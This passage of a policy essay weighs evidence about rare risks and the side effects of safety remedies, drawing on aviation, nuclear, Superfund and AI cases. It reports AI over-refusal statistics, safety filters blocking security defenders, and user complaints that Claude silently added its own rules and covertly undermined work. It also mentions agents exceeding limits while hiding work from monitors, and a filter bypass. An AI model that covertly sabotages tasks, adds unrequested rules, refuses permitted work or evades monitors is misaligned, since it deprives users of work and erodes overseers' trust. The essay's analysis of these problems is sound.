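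However, the chart is slow to detect a real increase. If the true average doubled to 8, the count would pass 10 in only about 18% of months, so the alarm would take five or six months on average. Many chart users therefore add a second rule, such as investigating after eight months in a row above the mean. The limit must also change with usage, because a company whose usage doubles should expect 8 incidents a month.

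Engineers should fix a known fault whatever the monthly incident count. If an investigation finds an open route from a test environment to the internet, they should close it. Deming's warning applies to changing the settings of the whole system because a number went up. A chart also counts a spam tip and a hospital breach as one incident each, so severe incidents need separate investigations.

### What counting cannot rule out

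A clean record is weaker evidence of safety than it looks. If each trial independently fails with probability p, the chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)^n, which is close to e^(−pn) when p is small. That chance drops to 5% when pn is about 3, so a system with no failures in n trials could still have a failure rate of nearly 3/n, a result statisticians call the *rule of three*. After 300 clean tests, the rate could still be nearly 1%. To show that a rate is below one in a million, a company would need about three million clean runs in conditions like those of real use.

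The space shuttle Challenger had made nine successful flights before it broke apart in 1986. The rule of three is only rough for so few flights, but the exact calculation puts the upper limit on the failure rate at 28%. Counting all 24 earlier shuttle flights lowers that limit to just under 12%. Engineers had specific evidence that the seals in the booster rockets were eroding, and a short run of successes should not have outweighed it.

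Analysts often try to learn about rare disasters from smaller, more frequent events, but the two may have different causes. Nuclear analysts face this problem when they decide what counts as an accident. One list has 67 events, another has nine core meltdowns up to 2010, and only Chernobyl and Fukushima reached the top of the international severity scale. A broader definition gives more data, but most of it is about events that weren't catastrophes. In *How Fukushima Dai-ichi core meltdown changed the probability of nuclear accidents* (2014), Escobar Rangel and Lévêque found that when they included lesser accidents, the events were no longer independent, so the simple formulas did not apply. For AI, 20 unwanted visa applications are almost no evidence of whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon.

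Small incidents help in estimating the chance of a large one when they are steps on the way to it. Suppose a catastrophe requires an agent to exceed its limits (one run in 1,000), monitors to miss it (one time in 50) and the agent to reach something fragile (one time in 200). The chance per run is then one in 10 million. Near misses give good evidence about the first two numbers, and if agents turn out to exceed their limits twice as often as people thought, the estimated chance of catastrophe doubles.

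The nuclear industry estimates the chance of a meltdown in this way. One industry estimate was a single core meltdown in 50,000 reactor-years, but the historical rate is about one in 1,500. *Estimating the frequency of nuclear accidents* (Raju, 2014) concluded that the accident record rules out the industry's figures at a very high level of confidence, even with reasonable allowance for changes in safety. However, Escobar Rangel and Lévêque's figure for 2011, after allowing for a trend, is close to the industry's latest estimates. A common weakness of such calculations is that they multiply the probabilities of the steps as though the steps were independent. They are not independent when an AI agent hides its work, because a missed alarm is then more likely when the agent exceeds its limits.

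### How much evidence to demand

If rare dangers leave so little trace, a government that waits for proof may not act until the disaster happens. In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) argue that demanding too much evidence is a cause of neglect. They were responding to politicians and researchers who wanted "evidence-based" AI policy, such as Governor Gavin Newsom, who vetoed a California safety bill in 2024 and called for rules based on empirical evidence.

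Casper and colleagues first argue that the existing evidence is biased towards certain risks. Companies choose what to disclose. When Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened users in 2023, the company fixed the problem but never published a report on the causes. Some harms are also easier to measure. Tests catch openly racist statements far more easily than subtle prejudices, and there is no record of dangers without precedent. Much of the research also comes from companies that regulation would affect. This worries Casper and colleagues because the tobacco and fossil fuel industries spent decades asking for more research to delay action.

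Casper and colleagues divide regulation into two kinds. *Substantive* rules limit what developers may do, such as a ban on releasing a certain model. *Process* rules limit how they do it, for example by requiring them to register models, assess risks and report incidents. Casper and colleagues accept that poor evidence can be a legitimate reason to postpone substantive rules, but they think it is a reason to adopt process rules sooner, because these rules produce the missing evidence. They list 15 process measures. Of the seven jurisdictions they compared in February 2025, only Brazil and the EU had enacted a duty to report incidents.

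Rishi Bommasani and sixteen co-authors made a reasonable case in 2024 that "highly committal" policies should meet a high standard of evidence, since a bad rule can do lasting damage. Casper and colleagues, who disagree, point out that five of the seventeen had company ties that the article did not disclose. Those ties are a good reason to read the argument carefully, but they do not refute it. The two groups are closer than their tone suggests, because Bommasani's group also wanted incident reporting, and Casper's group would let some substantive rules wait.

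The harder disagreement is about substantive measures against a danger that has left little evidence, such as limits on the tests that companies run on their strongest models. Comparing the downsides of each option, as in the first days of an incident, is more useful here than a fixed standard of proof. A limit that is reversible and does little harm can be worthwhile even if the danger has a probability of only 1%, while a permanent limit that does more harm may need much better evidence. A single standard would risk being too strict for the first limit, which leads to neglect, or too lax for the second, which leads to overcorrection.

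Casper and colleagues probably underrate the downside of process rules, which they call practically negligible. They note that lawyers advise companies not to put dangers in writing, because the documents can lose a lawsuit, and they want mandatory records for that reason. But a company that must report whatever it finds can also choose to look less hard, which is a bigger problem than the paperwork. Hoefer sees the same tension in the new federal guidance, since a candid report is as useful to a prosecutor as to an engineer. Regulators could reduce the problem by requiring a minimum search as well as a report, and by publishing the number of runs searched next to the number of incidents found, so that the company that looks hardest does not appear to be the most dangerous.

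## Counting the new risks a remedy creates

A remedy can work as intended and still leave people in more danger, because they change their behaviour in response. Parents who must pay for an extra plane seat may drive instead, and a distressed person whom one chatbot turns away may try a less careful one. Sunstein (2005), in *Precautions against What?*, argued that every precaution creates hazards of its own, since there are risks on all sides of a decision. He thought a cautious choice often looks obvious only because the availability heuristic makes one of those risks stand out.

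To find the others, a responder can ask who will behave differently because of the remedy, what they will do instead, and how dangerous that is. The answers multiply:

added harm = people affected × share who switch × extra danger per switch

Suppose a rule affects a million people and prevents 10 deaths a year, but each person who switches to an alternative runs an extra 1-in-20,000 risk of death each year. If everyone switched, 50 more people would die each year, so the rule causes more deaths than it prevents if more than 20% switch. The share who will switch is usually the hardest number to estimate, but a responder who knows the break-even share only has to judge whether the actual share is likely to be above or below it.

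### Driving instead of flying

After the hijackings of 11 September 2001, many Americans stopped flying and some drove instead, which is far more dangerous per mile. The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer compared the fatal crashes in each month after the attacks with those in the same months of the previous five years. In 2004 he estimated that about 350 more people than usual died on the roads in the last three months of 2001, more than died aboard the four hijacked planes. In *Out of the frying pan into the fire* (2006) he extended the count to twelve months and estimated about 1,500 extra deaths.

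In *Driving fatalities after 9/11* (2009), the economists Garrick Blalock, Vrinda Kadiyali and Daniel Simon estimated that there were 327 extra driving deaths a month in late 2001, and as many as 2,300 in all. Their statistical model allowed for long-term trends, weather and road conditions.

That makes about 980 deaths for the last three months of 2001, compared with Gigerenzer's 350. The gap presumably comes from different assumptions about how many people would have died without the attacks. Around 3,500 people died on American roads in a typical month, so a 5% error in that baseline changes the estimate by 175 deaths a month, or 525 over the three months, which is more than Gigerenzer's entire estimate.

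A rough check suggests that switching alone can't explain either total. Americans flew about 500 billion passenger-miles a year on domestic routes before the attacks. If that had fallen by 12% over the next year, and everyone who stayed off a plane had driven the same distance alone, they would have driven an extra 60 billion miles. At the 2001 rate of about 1.5 deaths per 100 million miles, about 900 people would have died. Since many people cancelled their trips and others shared cars, a few hundred is more likely. If the rest of the rise was real, something else must have caused it. A team led by the psychologist Jenny Su found in 2009 that the increase was largest in the Northeast, where drink- and drug-driving offences had also gone up, and suggested that stress had made people drive worse.

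Fear, rather than regulation, caused most of this switching. But Blalock, Kadiyali and Simon also studied a remedy, the screening of all checked bags, which American airports introduced at different times in 2002. By comparing airports, they found that screening cut passenger numbers by about 6%. They estimated that this led to about 129 more road deaths in the last three months of that year. By the rough check above, the number was at most about 110, so their estimate is probably too high as well. Even a few dozen deaths in three months would be a lot for a measure whose benefits nobody could observe.

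### A rule that regulators declined to make

In the United States, children under two may fly free on an adult's lap. In 1989 a United Airlines jet crash-landed at Sioux City, Iowa, and a toddler whose mother could not hold on to him died. The NTSB asked the FAA to require child seats. The FAA declined and formally withdrew the idea in 2005, reasoning that parents would have to buy another ticket and some would drive instead.

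Thomas Newman, Brian Johnston and David Grossman tested that argument in a medical journal in 2003. They estimated that child seats would prevent about 0.4 deaths a year in air crashes, and that extra road deaths would cancel this benefit once 5% to 10% of the families switched to driving. At that rate, if every family had switched, four to eight more people would have died on the roads each year.

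The NTSB disputed the forecast that families would drive instead of fly, and the FAA could not check it in advance. Although that forecast got the attention, the rule would have cost too much even if no family switched to driving. Newman and his colleagues calculated that each extra dollar a family paid per round trip would add about $6.4 million to the cost of preventing one death. At an extra $200 per trip, preventing one death would cost nearly $1.3 billion, more than a hundred times the $9 million at which US transport officials valued a life a decade later.

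If airlines had offered infants' seats at a steep discount, fewer families would have switched to driving, and the rule would have cost less per death prevented. A redesign like this is worth looking for before dropping a remedy because of its side effects.

### The locked cockpit door

After 2001 the FAA made airlines fit cockpit doors that could withstand intruders and bullets, and other countries did the same. Crew outside could enter an emergency code, but a pilot inside could override it, in case a hijacker had forced somebody to reveal the code. On 24 March 2015 the co-pilot of a Germanwings A320 waited for the captain to leave the cockpit, locked him out and flew the plane into the French Alps, killing all 150 people aboard.

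It had happened before, in November 2013, when the captain of a Mozambican airliner locked out his co-pilot and crashed in Namibia, killing 33 people. That crash got far less attention, and European airlines continued to let a pilot stay alone in the cockpit.

The two crashes killed 183 people, while the attacks of 2001 killed nearly 3,000. On these figures, the doors were worthwhile if they had more than about a 6% chance of preventing one attack on that scale. The true threshold is lower, because pilots can also crash aircraft without a locked door. American investigators concluded that an EgyptAir co-pilot crashed a Boeing 767 into the Atlantic in 1999, before the new doors, but Egypt disputed this. The doors are also only part of the reason there has not been another attack, because passengers who remembered 2001 would probably have fought any new hijackers.

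Three days after the Germanwings crash, Europe's aviation safety agency recommended that airlines keep two people in the cockpit at all times, as US airlines already did. When one pilot went to the toilet, a flight attendant would step in. This might have prevented the crash, if the attendant had been able to open the door. But the change also kept the door open for longer, giving a hijacker more time to get in, and it put more people within reach of the controls. In 2016 the agency let airlines assess the risks and decide whether to keep the practice. German airlines dropped it in 2017, saying that it had not made flying safer.

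The French investigators of the 2015 Germanwings crash focused on the co-pilot's mental illness and did not recommend changing the cockpit door. A doctor had recommended psychiatric hospital treatment two weeks before the crash, but nobody had told the airline. The investigators wanted clearer rules on when doctors should warn the authorities, but a pilot who expects a doctor to report him may stop seeing doctors. The investigators therefore also recommended reducing what pilots lose, such as their income, when they become unfit to fly.

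### The defenders whom the filters blocked

Safety filters on AI models have also blocked legitimate users, including Hugging Face when it tried to analyze the July attack. The log held more than 17,000 events and was full of live attack commands and malicious code. PromptArmor's *How OpenAI Hacked Hugging Face* quotes Hugging Face's later technical account, in which Claude Opus and Fable refused "a large part of that work".

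Hugging Face used the Chinese model GLM-5.2 as a substitute and finished in hours an analysis that would usually take days. Running the model in-house also kept stolen credentials from leaving the company. The refusals therefore seem to have caused some delay, though Hugging Face has not published how much. A smaller victim, without spare hardware or staff who could set up a model during an attack, would have fared worse. The refusals also did nothing to stop the attack, because the attacking models were running with reduced safeguards inside OpenAI.

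OpenAI responded by admitting Hugging Face to its trusted access programme, which gives vetted security teams wider use of its models. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, which it expanded in October, is a general policy and not a reply to Hugging Face. Under the program, ordinary users can check their own code and sort through security alerts, but filters may interrupt work such as malware analysis. Approved professionals face fewer blocks, and Anthropic aims to answer applications within seven business days.

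The attack on Hugging Face lasted about four days, so a victim who applied for an exception on the first day could still have been waiting when it ended. Rob T. Lee, who helped write an industry post-mortem, wrote in an article for SANS, "An exception process is not a fallback; a tested model is." Hugging Face gives defenders the same advice. Approval helps organisations that apply before they need it, but most of those that will need it don't yet know they will.

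### How often models refuse harmless work

Blocking and refusal rates vary greatly by subject. *GlobeBench* (Saban, Bannur and colleagues, 2026) asked 20 models to predict how software, games and databases would respond to an action. Anthropic's filters, mostly those against hacking, blocked Claude Fable 5 on 80% of the 1,632 tasks, Opus 5 on 64%, and the newer Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5 on about 41%. No other company's filters blocked anything. But in *HealthBench-Psych* (2026), a test of 610 mental health conversations, Fable 5 refused three and Opus 5 refused ten.

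Ordinary users trigger the safeguards at a different rate from either the 80% or the 0.5% figure. The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, guessed that Fable 5's safeguards fired on about 5% of everyday requests, which then went to an older model, Opus. He argued that the realistic alternative was getting Opus every time, because Anthropic would not have released Fable without the safeguards. This is the right comparison for judging the release, but it doesn't show whether a better filter could have done the same job.

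Comparing refusal rates can also favor the wrong model. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) used protein-design requests in sets of three that differed only in the target: a harmless human protein, a protein from a dangerous germ, or a toxin or tightly controlled pathogen. It scored each model by subtracting its refusal rate on the harmless group from its rate on the most dangerous one. Grok 4.20 scored best, at 0.79, but ranked only seventh in overall refusals. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 65% lower than earlier versions and was no better at refusing the most dangerous requests, so its extra refusals were of harmless ones. Three models refused only one in 75 attempts at requests that any sound model should refuse. *RefusalBench* framed even the most dangerous targets as ordinary research, so some of the refusals that raised a model's score may also have been mistakes.

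Honest users can't easily get past a filter by explaining themselves. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) analysed 2,390 requests from students defending computer networks in a competition. The models, which dated from 2024, refused 12% of the requests overall and 34% of those about analysing malware, counting vague answers as refusals. These rates are now out of date. The models refused 22% of the requests in which students said they had permission, but 14% of the same requests once the researchers removed that claim. Claiming permission made things worse for the students, but attackers also claim to have it. Identity checks outside the conversation, like those in the access programmes, are much harder to fake.

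### What a stricter filter buys

Suppose a company handles 10 million requests a day, of which 100 are harmful. Its filter's looser setting catches 90% of the harmful requests and wrongly blocks 0.1% of the rest. The stricter setting catches 97% and wrongly blocks 1%.

| Per day | Looser setting | Stricter setting |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests caught | 90 | 97 |
| Harmful requests missed | 10 | 3 |
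| Harmless requests blocked | about 10,000 | about 100,000 |
| Share of blocks that are correct | 1 in 112 | 1 in 1,030 |

The stricter setting catches 7 more harmful requests and blocks about 90,000 more harmless ones, or nearly 13,000 for each additional harmful request caught. Harmful requests are so rare that almost every block is a mistake at either setting, even though both sound accurate.

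The stricter setting is still worthwhile if blocking one harmful request is worth more than 13,000 times the cost of a false block. Suppose the extra catches are mostly fraudulent emails that would each do $5,000 of damage on average. The stricter setting is then worthwhile only if a false block costs users less than about 39 cents. Suppose instead that each catch is a request for help with a biological weapon, with a 1-in-100,000 chance of contributing to a disaster that would cost $1 trillion. The expected damage is then $10 million per request, and the stricter setting is worthwhile even if every false block costs $780. In both cases the responder should count only the harm that the person couldn't have done with another tool.

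*Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that Anthropic launched the model with almost all biology requests blocked because misuse might be catastrophic and perfecting the filter first would have delayed the release by weeks or months. In August, Anthropic rewrote the filter's rules and cut the number of biology requests diverted to a weaker model by about 85%. Virology, toxicology and molecular design requests still go to the weaker model. Starting strict and loosening later is sensible when misuse could be catastrophic. But Anthropic didn't report how many dangerous requests each version missed, so outsiders can't weigh the benefits of either version against its risks.

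The case is weaker for a filter Anthropic added in June to stop the bypass that led to the export controls on Fable 5. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the new filter blocks that technique in over 99% of cases but also blocks harmless coding and debugging requests more often. Every other model Anthropic tested, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit code that Fable 5 wrote in the demonstration. Anthropic had a reason to play down the danger, but if its tests were right, the filter removed almost no risk. That would make it an overcorrection as a safety measure, even though it may have helped get the model back on sale.

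The overall false-block rate can also hide which users are affected. Suppose 200,000 of the 10 million daily requests concern computer security, and all the false blocks fall on them. The looser setting then blocks 5% of honest security work and the stricter one blocks half of it. Other users notice nothing, but the people affected are the ones most likely to be stopping attacks.

A company could avoid choosing between the two settings by having a slower, more careful model recheck the requests on which they disagree. If that model released 95% of the harmless requests and held 6 of the 7 harmful ones, false blocks would rise by 4,500 instead of 90,000, or 750 for each additional harmful request caught.

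### The dispute over "overcaution"

In November 2026 Claude users complained that it was secretly undermining their work, which is harder to count than a refusal. Pearl (2026), in *One AI Company’s ‘Overcaution’ Seems to Be Many Users’ ‘Sabotage’*, reports that the developer Pietro Schirano accused Claude models of trying to sabotage machine-learning research "at every stage". Jake Kozloski, who runs a dating company, said Claude had silently added rules to ignore users' skin-tone preferences and had undermined a feature that estimated IQ. Plenty of people disliked what he was building, but that was a reason for Claude to refuse openly, not to pretend to comply.

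Edwin Wee Arbus, a spokesman for Anthropic, denied that the company trains Claude to sabotage work. He said some reports looked like "overcaution", in which Claude sticks too rigidly to rules it made for itself during a long task, and that users could ask Claude to remove those rules. He added that Anthropic had limited some of Fable 5.2's AI research skills during training, so some users may have run into a deliberate limit.

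Anthropic's history made the denial harder to believe. In June it launched Fable 5 with safeguards that weakened the model's help with some AI development work without notifying the user. After an outcry, the company apologised and said it had made the wrong trade-off.

A handful of complaints can't show how common overcaution is or what causes it. Training models harder to stay within their limits, as Anthropic did after its October disclosures, might cause it, but that is a guess. The dispute does show why safeguards should be visible. Hugging Face's staff saw the refusals and switched to another model, while a user who gets worse work without being told may build on it. An attacker who sees a refusal knows to try again with different wording, which is an argument for hiding safeguards. But a capability would have to be very dangerous to justify giving honest users work they can't trust.

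### When a side effect is an excuse

Companies and their allies often warn about side effects because they dislike a rule for other reasons. Brian Williamson, a consultant who has worked for technology companies and governments, argued in an article for the think tank CEPA that the Hugging Face case shows the danger of rushing into new AI laws. One of his examples was the EU's requirement that chatbots disclose that they are chatbots, which he said might stop defenders from using them to waste attackers' time. But the AI companies' own filters, not a law, blocked Hugging Face's analysis.

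David Sacks, who in June had explained why the government acted against Anthropic, drew a similar lesson in July. *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model* (Forlini, 2026) reports that he saw "no reason to limit American models" on tasks that Chinese ones handle without trouble. That view is hard to reconcile with the June order, which officials imposed because they thought Fable's limits were too weak. Anthropic tightened those limits after the order.

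Some warnings that a remedy would create new risks have turned out to be wrong. In 1975 the economist Sam Peltzman argued that American car safety rules had not reduced road deaths, because better-protected drivers took more risks and killed more pedestrians. The economists Alma Cohen and Liran Einav tested this idea in 2003 and found that wearing seat belts did reduce deaths, with no significant sign that belted drivers endangered other people. In 2002 the legal scholars Samuel Rascoff and Richard Revesz objected more broadly that analysts look for the harmful side effects of rules and ignore the helpful ones. For example, a test environment that contains AI agents also helps protect against hackers.

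Someone who claims that a remedy will backfire should meet the same standard of evidence as someone who claims that it will work. That means providing:

- the group that will change its behaviour, and what it will do instead;
- an estimate of the added harm in the same units as the benefit, or at least the break-even share;
- evidence that people have switched in a similar case, such as the comparison of airports that began screening bags at different times;
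- a reason why a cheaper design, such as a discounted seat or approved access for defenders, would not solve the problem;
- any helpful side effects, counted in the same way.

Hugging Face's complaint does fairly well on this list. The company named the blocked work, the substitute and the reason for the block, but not the length of the delay. Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026) reported that nearly 150 security leaders had signed a letter about the June order. They would bear the harm themselves, but to show how much the order weakened defences, they would need to count the flaws that went unfixed during the 18 days, allowing for those that other models could have found.

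## Keeping other risks in view

Crowding out happens when the attention given to one incident causes people to lose protection they had, or were about to get, against another risk. Critics of a response to an incident often complain of crowding out, but many of them show only that the money would have done more good elsewhere, which is true of a lot of spending.

### What would prove it

Anyone making that claim needs to show that spending, staff or enforcement elsewhere is lower than it would otherwise have been. Suppose a regulator has 30 food inspectors and moves 10 of them to toys after a toy scandal. If it had already planned to cut the food inspectors to 22, the scandal accounts for only two of the ten lost. Crowding out can also happen when nothing is cut. If the regulator had kept all 30 but dropped a plan to hire ten more because of the scandal, it would have ten fewer food inspectors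 than it otherwise would.

It is hard to measure how attention affects the response to a disaster, because we can't see what would have happened with more or less attention. In 2007 the economists Thomas Eisensee and David Strömberg got around this by studying the US government's response to about 5,000 natural disasters between 1968 and 2002. The government was less likely to send relief when a disaster coincided with other big news, such as the Olympic Games. The Games don't affect how badly earthquake victims need help, so the difference almost certainly came from how much attention the disasters received.

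Staff records can also show whether the response to one risk has taken people away from work on others. After the attacks of September 2001, the FBI openly moved agents from ordinary crime to counterterrorism. The Justice Department's inspector general later found that the FBI had opened 45% fewer criminal cases in 2004 than in 2000. Most of that drop was probably due to the move, which may still have been right given what the FBI knew at the time.

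### From Love Canal to Superfund

Love Canal, the case that critics of overreaction cite most often, is weaker evidence than either of these. Between 1942 and 1953 the Hooker Chemical Company buried more than 21,000 tons of waste in the abandoned waterway in Niagara Falls, New York. It then covered the waste with dirt and sold the land to the local school board for $1. A school and more than 200 houses were later built in the area. After heavy rain in the mid-1970s, chemicals came back to the surface.

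Kuran and Sunstein use what happened next as an example of an availability cascade. Tests found low levels of carcinogens in basements near the dump, which the EPA did not consider threatening. Lois Gibbs, a resident, read alarming stories in the local paper and organised her neighbours. In August 1978 New York State declared a health emergency and soon agreed to move 239 families. In May 1980 the press reported a leaked study, done without a control group, that had found chromosome damage in 11 of 36 residents. Residents then took two EPA officials hostage, and the next day President Carter ordered the relocation of another 700 families.

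Later that year Congress passed the Superfund law, which provided $1.6 billion over five years to clean up abandoned waste sites. *The Love Canal Story Is Not Finished* (Clapp, 2009) also traces the law to Love Canal and similar evacuations elsewhere. However, the EPA had started drafting such a law before the story broke in 1978, so some version might have passed eventually, though probably later and with less money.

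By 1994 Congress had allocated $13.6 billion to Superfund. Kuran and Sunstein argue that tax incentives and information campaigns on diet and exercise could probably have saved tens of thousands of lives a year for much less. They don't measure this or show that Superfund took money from any diet programme. Most of the first $1.6 billion came from new taxes on oil and chemical companies, which Congress would probably not have raised to pay for exercise campaigns. The EPA's other programmes did shrink in the early 1980s, when the Reagan administration cut the agency's budget by about a fifth. But the administration wanted a smaller EPA regardless of Love Canal, so the cut doesn't prove that Superfund crowded out those programmes.

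### What the cleanups bought

Superfund may still have wasted money. Love Canal seems to have done less damage to residents' long-term health than people feared. In *Cancer Incidence among Former Love Canal Residents* (2009), Gensburg, Pantea and colleagues counted 304 cancers among 5,052 former residents between 1979 and 1996, about 5% fewer than expected from rates in the rest of the state. In *Mortality among Former Love Canal Residents* (2008), they found 4% more deaths than expected. Either difference could easily be due to chance. Bladder and kidney cancers were more than 40% above the expected number, but there were too few cases to rule out chance. The cancer study left out diagnoses before 1979. Because the state had moved many residents away, neither study shows what would have happened if they had stayed.

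The economists James Hamilton and Kip Viscusi studied cleanups at 150 sites. According to Wilson Quarterly's *Superfund Waste*, these would cost $2.2 billion and prevent 731 cancers, or about $3 million for each cancer. That average looks reasonable, since US agencies have been willing to pay more than that to prevent a death. But at 101 of the sites, each cancer prevented would cost over $100 million. Those sites could prevent at most 22 cancers even if they used the entire $2.2 billion, so the other 49 must account for at least 709. On these figures, the programme was good value at a few dozen sites and very poor value at most of the others.

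The EPA's way of estimating risk made the two kinds of site hard to tell apart. People lived on only 14 of the 150 sites, but the agency gave hypothetical future residents the same weight as real ones. It also combined several high-end assumptions, such as the highest concentration of a chemical and heavy exposure to it. If four such values each had a 5% chance of being exceeded, the chance that the true risk was as high as the EPA's estimate would be about 1 in 2,000, under the common assumption that the quantities are independent and lognormal with equal spread. Viscusi and Gayer (2015), in *Behavioral Public Choice*, put it at under 1 in 100,000, but that is the chance that all four values are exceeded at once, and the true risk could also reach the estimate if one quantity were extremely high. Either way, the estimate is far too high, and by different amounts at different sites.

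On the other hand, the benefit figures leave out harms other than cancer. A critic in Issues in Science and Technology's *The Superfund Debate* points out that at old mines, which are among the most expensive sites to clean, the main danger is often damage to the nervous system from lead.

Later research found another benefit. In *Superfund Cleanups and Infant Health*, Currie, Greenstone and Moretti (2011) studied births in five large states from 1989 to 2003, comparing mothers living within 2 kilometres of a site with mothers living 2 to 5 kilometres away, before and after a cleanup. Families in both rings share much the same hospitals and local economy, so an improvement in the inner ring alone probably comes from the cleanup. Before cleanup, living close to a site was associated with a 20% to 25% higher risk of birth defects.

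This benefit depends on how many babies are born nearby. Suppose 3% of babies normally have a birth defect and 200 babies a year are born within 2 kilometres of a site. Removing the extra risk would prevent 1.2 to 1.5 defects a year, or 36 to 45 over 30 years. The average cleanup in Hamilton and Viscusi's sample cost about $15 million, or roughly $330,000 to $420,000 per defect prevented, which is excellent value. The same cleanup would prevent no birth defects at a site with no births nearby.

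Broader measures can miss a benefit like this. Greenstone and Justin Gallagher had earlier found that cleanups barely raised house prices, but they used the median price in each census tract. *The Benefits of Cleaning Superfund Sites*, from Duke's Nicholas School of the Environment, explains that a tract can be several kilometres across, while the harm from a site is often very local. Calling Superfund mostly waste is therefore too strong, but the case for choosing sites by the number of people exposed still holds after all of this research.

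### The EPA ranks its own problems

In 1987 about 75 EPA managers and experts compared 31 environmental problems to see whether the agency was working on the right ones, and published the results as *Unfinished Business*. They judged cancer, other health effects, ecological damage and damage to property separately, and did not try to add them up.

Morgenstern (1987), who directed policy analysis at the EPA, reported in *Priority-Setting at the Environmental Protection Agency, and Comparative Analysis of Environmental Problems* that the agency's effort was poorly matched to risk. The EPA was putting a lot of effort into waste sites and underground storage tanks, where experts saw low or medium risk, and little into indoor radon, other indoor air pollution, pesticides, the ozone layer or global warming, where they saw high risk. Overall, its priorities were closer to public opinion than to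 the experts' estimates. GAO later reported that the EPA's Science Advisory Board, a panel of outside scientists, had reached the same conclusion. In the EPA's *Reducing Risk* (1990), the board urged the agency to set priorities by comparing risks.

The public had some reason for its ranking. In polls described in EPA Journal's *Environmental Risk* (1987), 76% of people called chemical waste disposal one of the most serious environmental problems, but only 16% thought a site was close enough to threaten their own health. They seem to have understood that the danger was local. The experts assessed each problem's harm across the whole country, so a severe danger to a few neighbourhoods counted for little.

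The experts' ranking also has limits. They had good data on about 30 hazardous air pollutants, out of hundreds or possibly thousands, and had to guess about the rest. Some risks, such as industrial water pollution, looked low because the EPA was already spending a lot to control them, so cutting that spending could raise them again. Morgenstern thought this did not explain the low ranking of waste sites, which had received much less attention.

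*Unfinished Business* is good evidence that the EPA's effort was badly spread, but it describes a single point in time, so it can't show that Superfund took anything from the neglected problems. Indoor radon, for example, had no programme to take from. The EPA had no clear legal authority over indoor air, and few people knew that radon could build up to dangerous levels in ordinary homes until 1984, when a worker at a Pennsylvania nuclear plant set off the radiation alarms with radon from his own house.

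The way Congress wrote environmental laws is a more convincing reason to expect crowding out. Morgenstern says Congress set detailed goals with deadlines, more than the EPA could possibly meet, and did not accept more important work as an excuse for missing them. When each new law adds deadlines but too few staff, managers have to take people from work that has no deadline, however valuable it is. Lawmakers responding to an AI incident could avoid this by funding the new duty or by saying which old one may wait.

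### Ranking remedies in aviation

The EPA's experts ranked problems without comparing how much each remedy would achieve for its cost. The Commercial Aviation Safety Team (CAST), which brings together the FAA, airlines, manufacturers and unions, makes that comparison. It grew out of the White House commission that followed the TWA flight 800 crash. Although the commission was a response to one crash, it went beyond anti-terrorism measures and in 1997 set a target of cutting the rate of fatal airline accidents of every kind by 80% within ten years.

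CAST's method has four steps:

1. Analysts sort past accidents by type, such as losing control in flight or flying into the ground, and trace how each one unfolded.
2. They score each possible remedy on how likely it would have been to prevent those accidents, how sure they are, and how common the problem will be in future.
3. They compare that score with the money, time and difficulty involved.
4. CAST adopts the remedies that remove the most risk for the effort. Its members then carry them out, mostly voluntarily, and track progress.

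Under this method, a new crash counts as one more accident in a long record. It can move a remedy up the list, but the other remedies stay on it.

The FAA reports that the risk of dying on an American commercial flight fell by 83% between 1998 and 2008. It credits CAST along with new aircraft, regulations and other work, and it is right not to credit CAST alone. One of CAST's early priorities was equipment that warns pilots when they are flying towards the ground. Most airlines would have installed it without CAST, because the FAA made it compulsory in 2000 after a string of such crashes, including one in Colombia in 1995 that killed 159 people. Flying also became safer in Europe over the same years. And the commission chose its target just after a year in which two crashes had killed 340 people, so some improvement was likely by chance alone.

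CAST probably did speed up the adoption of many smaller measures that no regulator had ordered, but nobody has separated its share of the 83% from everything else. Researchers could try by checking whether the types of accident it tackled first declined sooner than those it tackled later.

A ranking can also leave a danger out. In January 2025 an army helicopter and an airliner collided near Washington's Reagan National Airport, killing 67 people. In existing data covering just over three years, the NTSB found more than 15,000 close encounters between helicopters and airliners there. Nobody had used that data to get the danger fixed.

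AI developers have had too few serious accidents to copy CAST exactly, but they have records of minor ones. OpenAI and Anthropic could take the tens of thousands of episodes they were reviewing in September and estimate how many each proposed control would have stopped per month of engineering work. That would rank everyday controls well, but it would be a poor guide to protection against rare catastrophes, which would need a separate ranking.

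### One EU law, two decisions

In 2026 the EU seemed to provide a clear example of crowding out in AI. Its AI Act, passed in 2024, was due to impose duties from August 2026 on the makers and users of "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants or decide who gets a loan. An amendment called the Digital Omnibus, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed those duties to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. The same amendment banned, from 2 December 2026, "nudification" apps, which turn ordinary photographs of people into fake nudes, and tools that generate sexual images of children.

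The European Commission proposed delaying the less newsworthy protections on 19 November 2025, before the Grok scandal. It said that the technical standards companies would need were late and that many member states had not yet appointed the authorities to enforce the rules. Businesses had also complained about the burden. Around the New Year, users of the social network X got its chatbot, Grok, to undress women and children in photographs. The European Parliament and the member states then added the ban to a bill that already contained the delay, and presented the ban as protecting people's dignity, especially that of women and children.

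The scandal therefore can't have caused the proposal to delay. It might have helped the delay pass, for instance if members who disliked postponing the duties accepted the ban in exchange, but evidence for that would have to come from the negotiators. The ban could also still crowd out other work if officials who were writing guidance on high-risk systems have moved to enforcing it. A simpler explanation for the different speeds is that a ban on one kind of app can be written in a few paragraphs, while duties covering recruitment, credit and policing depend on long technical standards. Congress faced the same difference with pilot training after the Colgan crash.

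### Which AI harms draw laws

Another way to look for neglect is to compare the harms people record with the harms lawmakers act on. The AI Incident Database, which collects news reports of harm involving AI, had numbered nearly 1,700 incidents by September 2026. *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) studied the 962 incidents in the database in March 2025. Incidents in which nobody knew who had built or run the system, most of them deepfakes (realistic fake images, video or audio), produced the strongest demand for legislation. Incidents in which a large technology company had both built and run the system often drew little or no formal response.

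Legislators have met some of that demand. Besides the EU's ban, a 2025 US law gives online platforms 48 hours to remove intimate images, including fakes, that were published without the consent of the person shown.

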